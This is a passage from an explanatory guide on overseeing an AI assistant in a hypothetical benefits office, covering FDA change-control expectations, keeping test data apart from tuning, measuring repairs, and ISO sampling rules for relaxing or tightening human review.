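The FDA also expects makers to compare each new version with both the original and the one just before it. Comparing it only with the previous version would let small declines add up. If the invented office accepted any update that raised the error rate by at most half a percentage point, six updates could take the rate from 2% to 5% without failing a test.

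The guidance includes questions for companies to consider, such as whether they have criteria for going back to a previous version, and whether they will rerun past patients' data on an updated model and tell people if their results change in a clinically meaningful way. An office could do the same with past refusals. If the new version recommends paying some of those claimants, an expert should look at their files again.

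The guidance is not binding, but a device that departs from its authorised plan may violate the law, and the FDA can take legal action. The examples are hypothetical, so they illustrate the agency's limits but not how well devices perform after such updates. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists a planned final guidance on change control plans for medical devices in general.

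The invented office could write its own one-page plan. It might approve in advance each April's new payment rates, corrections to documents in the search collection, and new wording in letter templates, with a test and a fallback for each. The fallback for the April rates would have to be caseworkers calculating payments themselves, because the previous version would have last year's rates. The plan would not cover a new model for refusals.

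### Improving the system without spoiling the test

The errors that experts find are the best material for improving the assistant. But once the team has adjusted a prompt to get certain cases right, it can no longer use those cases to measure the error rate.

Choosing between versions can spoil a test even if nobody studies the individual cases. Suppose the team tries ten prompts on the same 300 cases, and each prompt has a true error rate of 4%. A prompt will make 12 errors on average, but some will make fewer by chance. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best of the ten will make about seven, for an apparent error rate of 2.3%. On 300 new cases, that prompt will make about 12.

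The FDA therefore separates the data used for training a model, choosing between versions (which it calls tuning data), and testing. Developers have no access to the test data. If a company plans to reuse test data, the agency asks what will stop its developers from learning too much about that data. It also asks how newer data will supplement or replace older data, so that the results represent current patients.

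An office with a steady supply of work can use each case first to test the assistant and then to improve it. Every week, experts score 200 corrections that the prompt's authors have never seen and record the error rate. The office then gives those cases to the authors, who use them to improve the assistant, and draws a new sample for the next week. The office should still avoid splitting a claimant's files between the test cases and the cases the authors have seen, because her March file may reveal the answer to her April one.

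The office keeps the cases that produced past errors and reruns them after each change to check that the errors are still fixed. A perfect score on these cases can't be used to estimate the system's error rate, since the team has built the system to pass them.

Corrections do not always improve a system. Buckley and colleagues improved a small grader by training it on expert scores, but putting scored examples in a prompt made results worse on one task. The memos to judges at the Board of Veterans' Appeals made no appreciable difference. An office that edits a prompt after reading its reviewers' notes differs somewhat from both cases, so it has to measure the effect of its own corrections.

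To test a repair, the office should run the old and new versions on the same new cases. Comparing the weeks before and after the repair is a poor test, because the office makes repairs after bad weeks. A bad week is partly bad luck, so the next one will probably look better whatever the office does. Suppose the old version makes 15 errors in 300 cases and the new one makes eight, having fixed ten errors and introduced three. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as ten to three would happen about 9% of the time, so the improvement is likely but not certain. The three new errors deserve a close look, because they may be more serious than the ten that were fixed.

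### When to relax or tighten review

If the repaired assistant does well for several months, the office will want to spend less time on reviews. Manufacturers have rules for this in ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), which covers goods that arrive in a continuing series of batches. The standard grew out of a US military one, according to Vandenbemden's *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (2026), and also applies to internal suppliers who pass products from one process to another. ISO includes administrative procedures among the things the standard can be used to assess.

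Inspection starts at a normal level. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* charts the rules from the standard's earlier edition. An inspector moves to tightened inspection when two out of five or fewer consecutive batches fail, and returns to normal after five accepted batches in a row. If five batches fail under tightened inspection, sampling stops. Moving from normal to reduced inspection requires a score of at least 30, built up through accepted batches, and a single failed batch ends reduced inspection. The older military rules, summarised in SQC Online's *Switching Rules (MIL-STD-105E, Z1.4)*, required ten accepted batches in a row for the same move. The 2026 edition of the ISO standard adds skip-lot inspection, in which inspectors skip randomly chosen batches from a producer that has qualified.

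The rules make it easier to lose trust than to gain it. ISO describes tightened inspection as automatic protection for the consumer, but leaves reduced inspection to the discretion of the responsible authority. ISO also intends the standard to be used for one producer with one production process. A new model is arguably a new process, so an office should start counting again after each model update.

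An office might make up its own simpler rule, such as relaxing review after five weekly samples of 50 with no errors. The table compares the results of this rule, for systems of different quality, with those of a rule that allows two errors in the same 250 checks.

| True error rate | Chance that five samples in a row have no errors | Average wait for five such samples | Chance of at most two errors in 250 checks |
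|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 29% | 11 weeks | 87% |
| 1% | 8% | 29 weeks | 54% |
| 2% | 0.6% | Nearly 5 years | 12% |
| 3% | 0.05% | 50 years | 2% |

A system with a 3% error rate passes the simple rule only about once in 2,000 tries. But a system with a 1% error rate, which may be good enough, passes only about once in 12. The rule is also less safe when reviewers miss errors. If they recognise only 60% of them, the system with a 3% error rate passes about once in 94 tries.

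The rule would be useless for letters, because an assistant that normally makes faults in 5% of them would pass only about three times in a million tries. The old military rule suits letters better. Suppose the office accepts each monthly sample of 100 with fewer than 12 faulty letters, and starts skipping the check in randomly chosen months after ten accepted samples in a row. An assistant with faults in 5% of letters would qualify at the first attempt 96% of the time, and one at the 10% limit only 3% of the time. Since each skipped month saves little more than three hours, the office may reasonably decide to keep checking every month.

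For corrections, the simple rule wastes information, because experts already check 200 a week. The office could instead require at most 12 errors in 1,000 checks over five weeks. An assistant with a 2% error rate, the limit for full use, would pass about 4% of the time, and one with a 1% error rate would pass 79% of the time. If the assistant passes, experts could stop reading all the corrections it marks as doubtful. At an overall error rate of 2%, 8% of those were wrong, so reading them was worthwhile. If the overall rate has halved and the doubtful corrections have improved in proportion, 4% of them are wrong, which is below the break-even rate of 6.9%. Experts continue to check the random sample, and after a single confirmed alarm they go back to reading every doubtful correction the same day.

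For refusals, the simple rule is too lenient. Showing an error rate below 1% takes 299 clean checks, but the rule requires only 250. If experts recognise 60% of errors, an assistant with a 1% error rate passes 22% of the time. The office has also decided that an expert will read every refusal before a claimant loses money, however good the results are. It can reduce only the extra checks, such as having two experts score some refusals independently. Before it does, it should plant some errors, because a run of clean weeks could also mean that its experts have stopped noticing mistakes.
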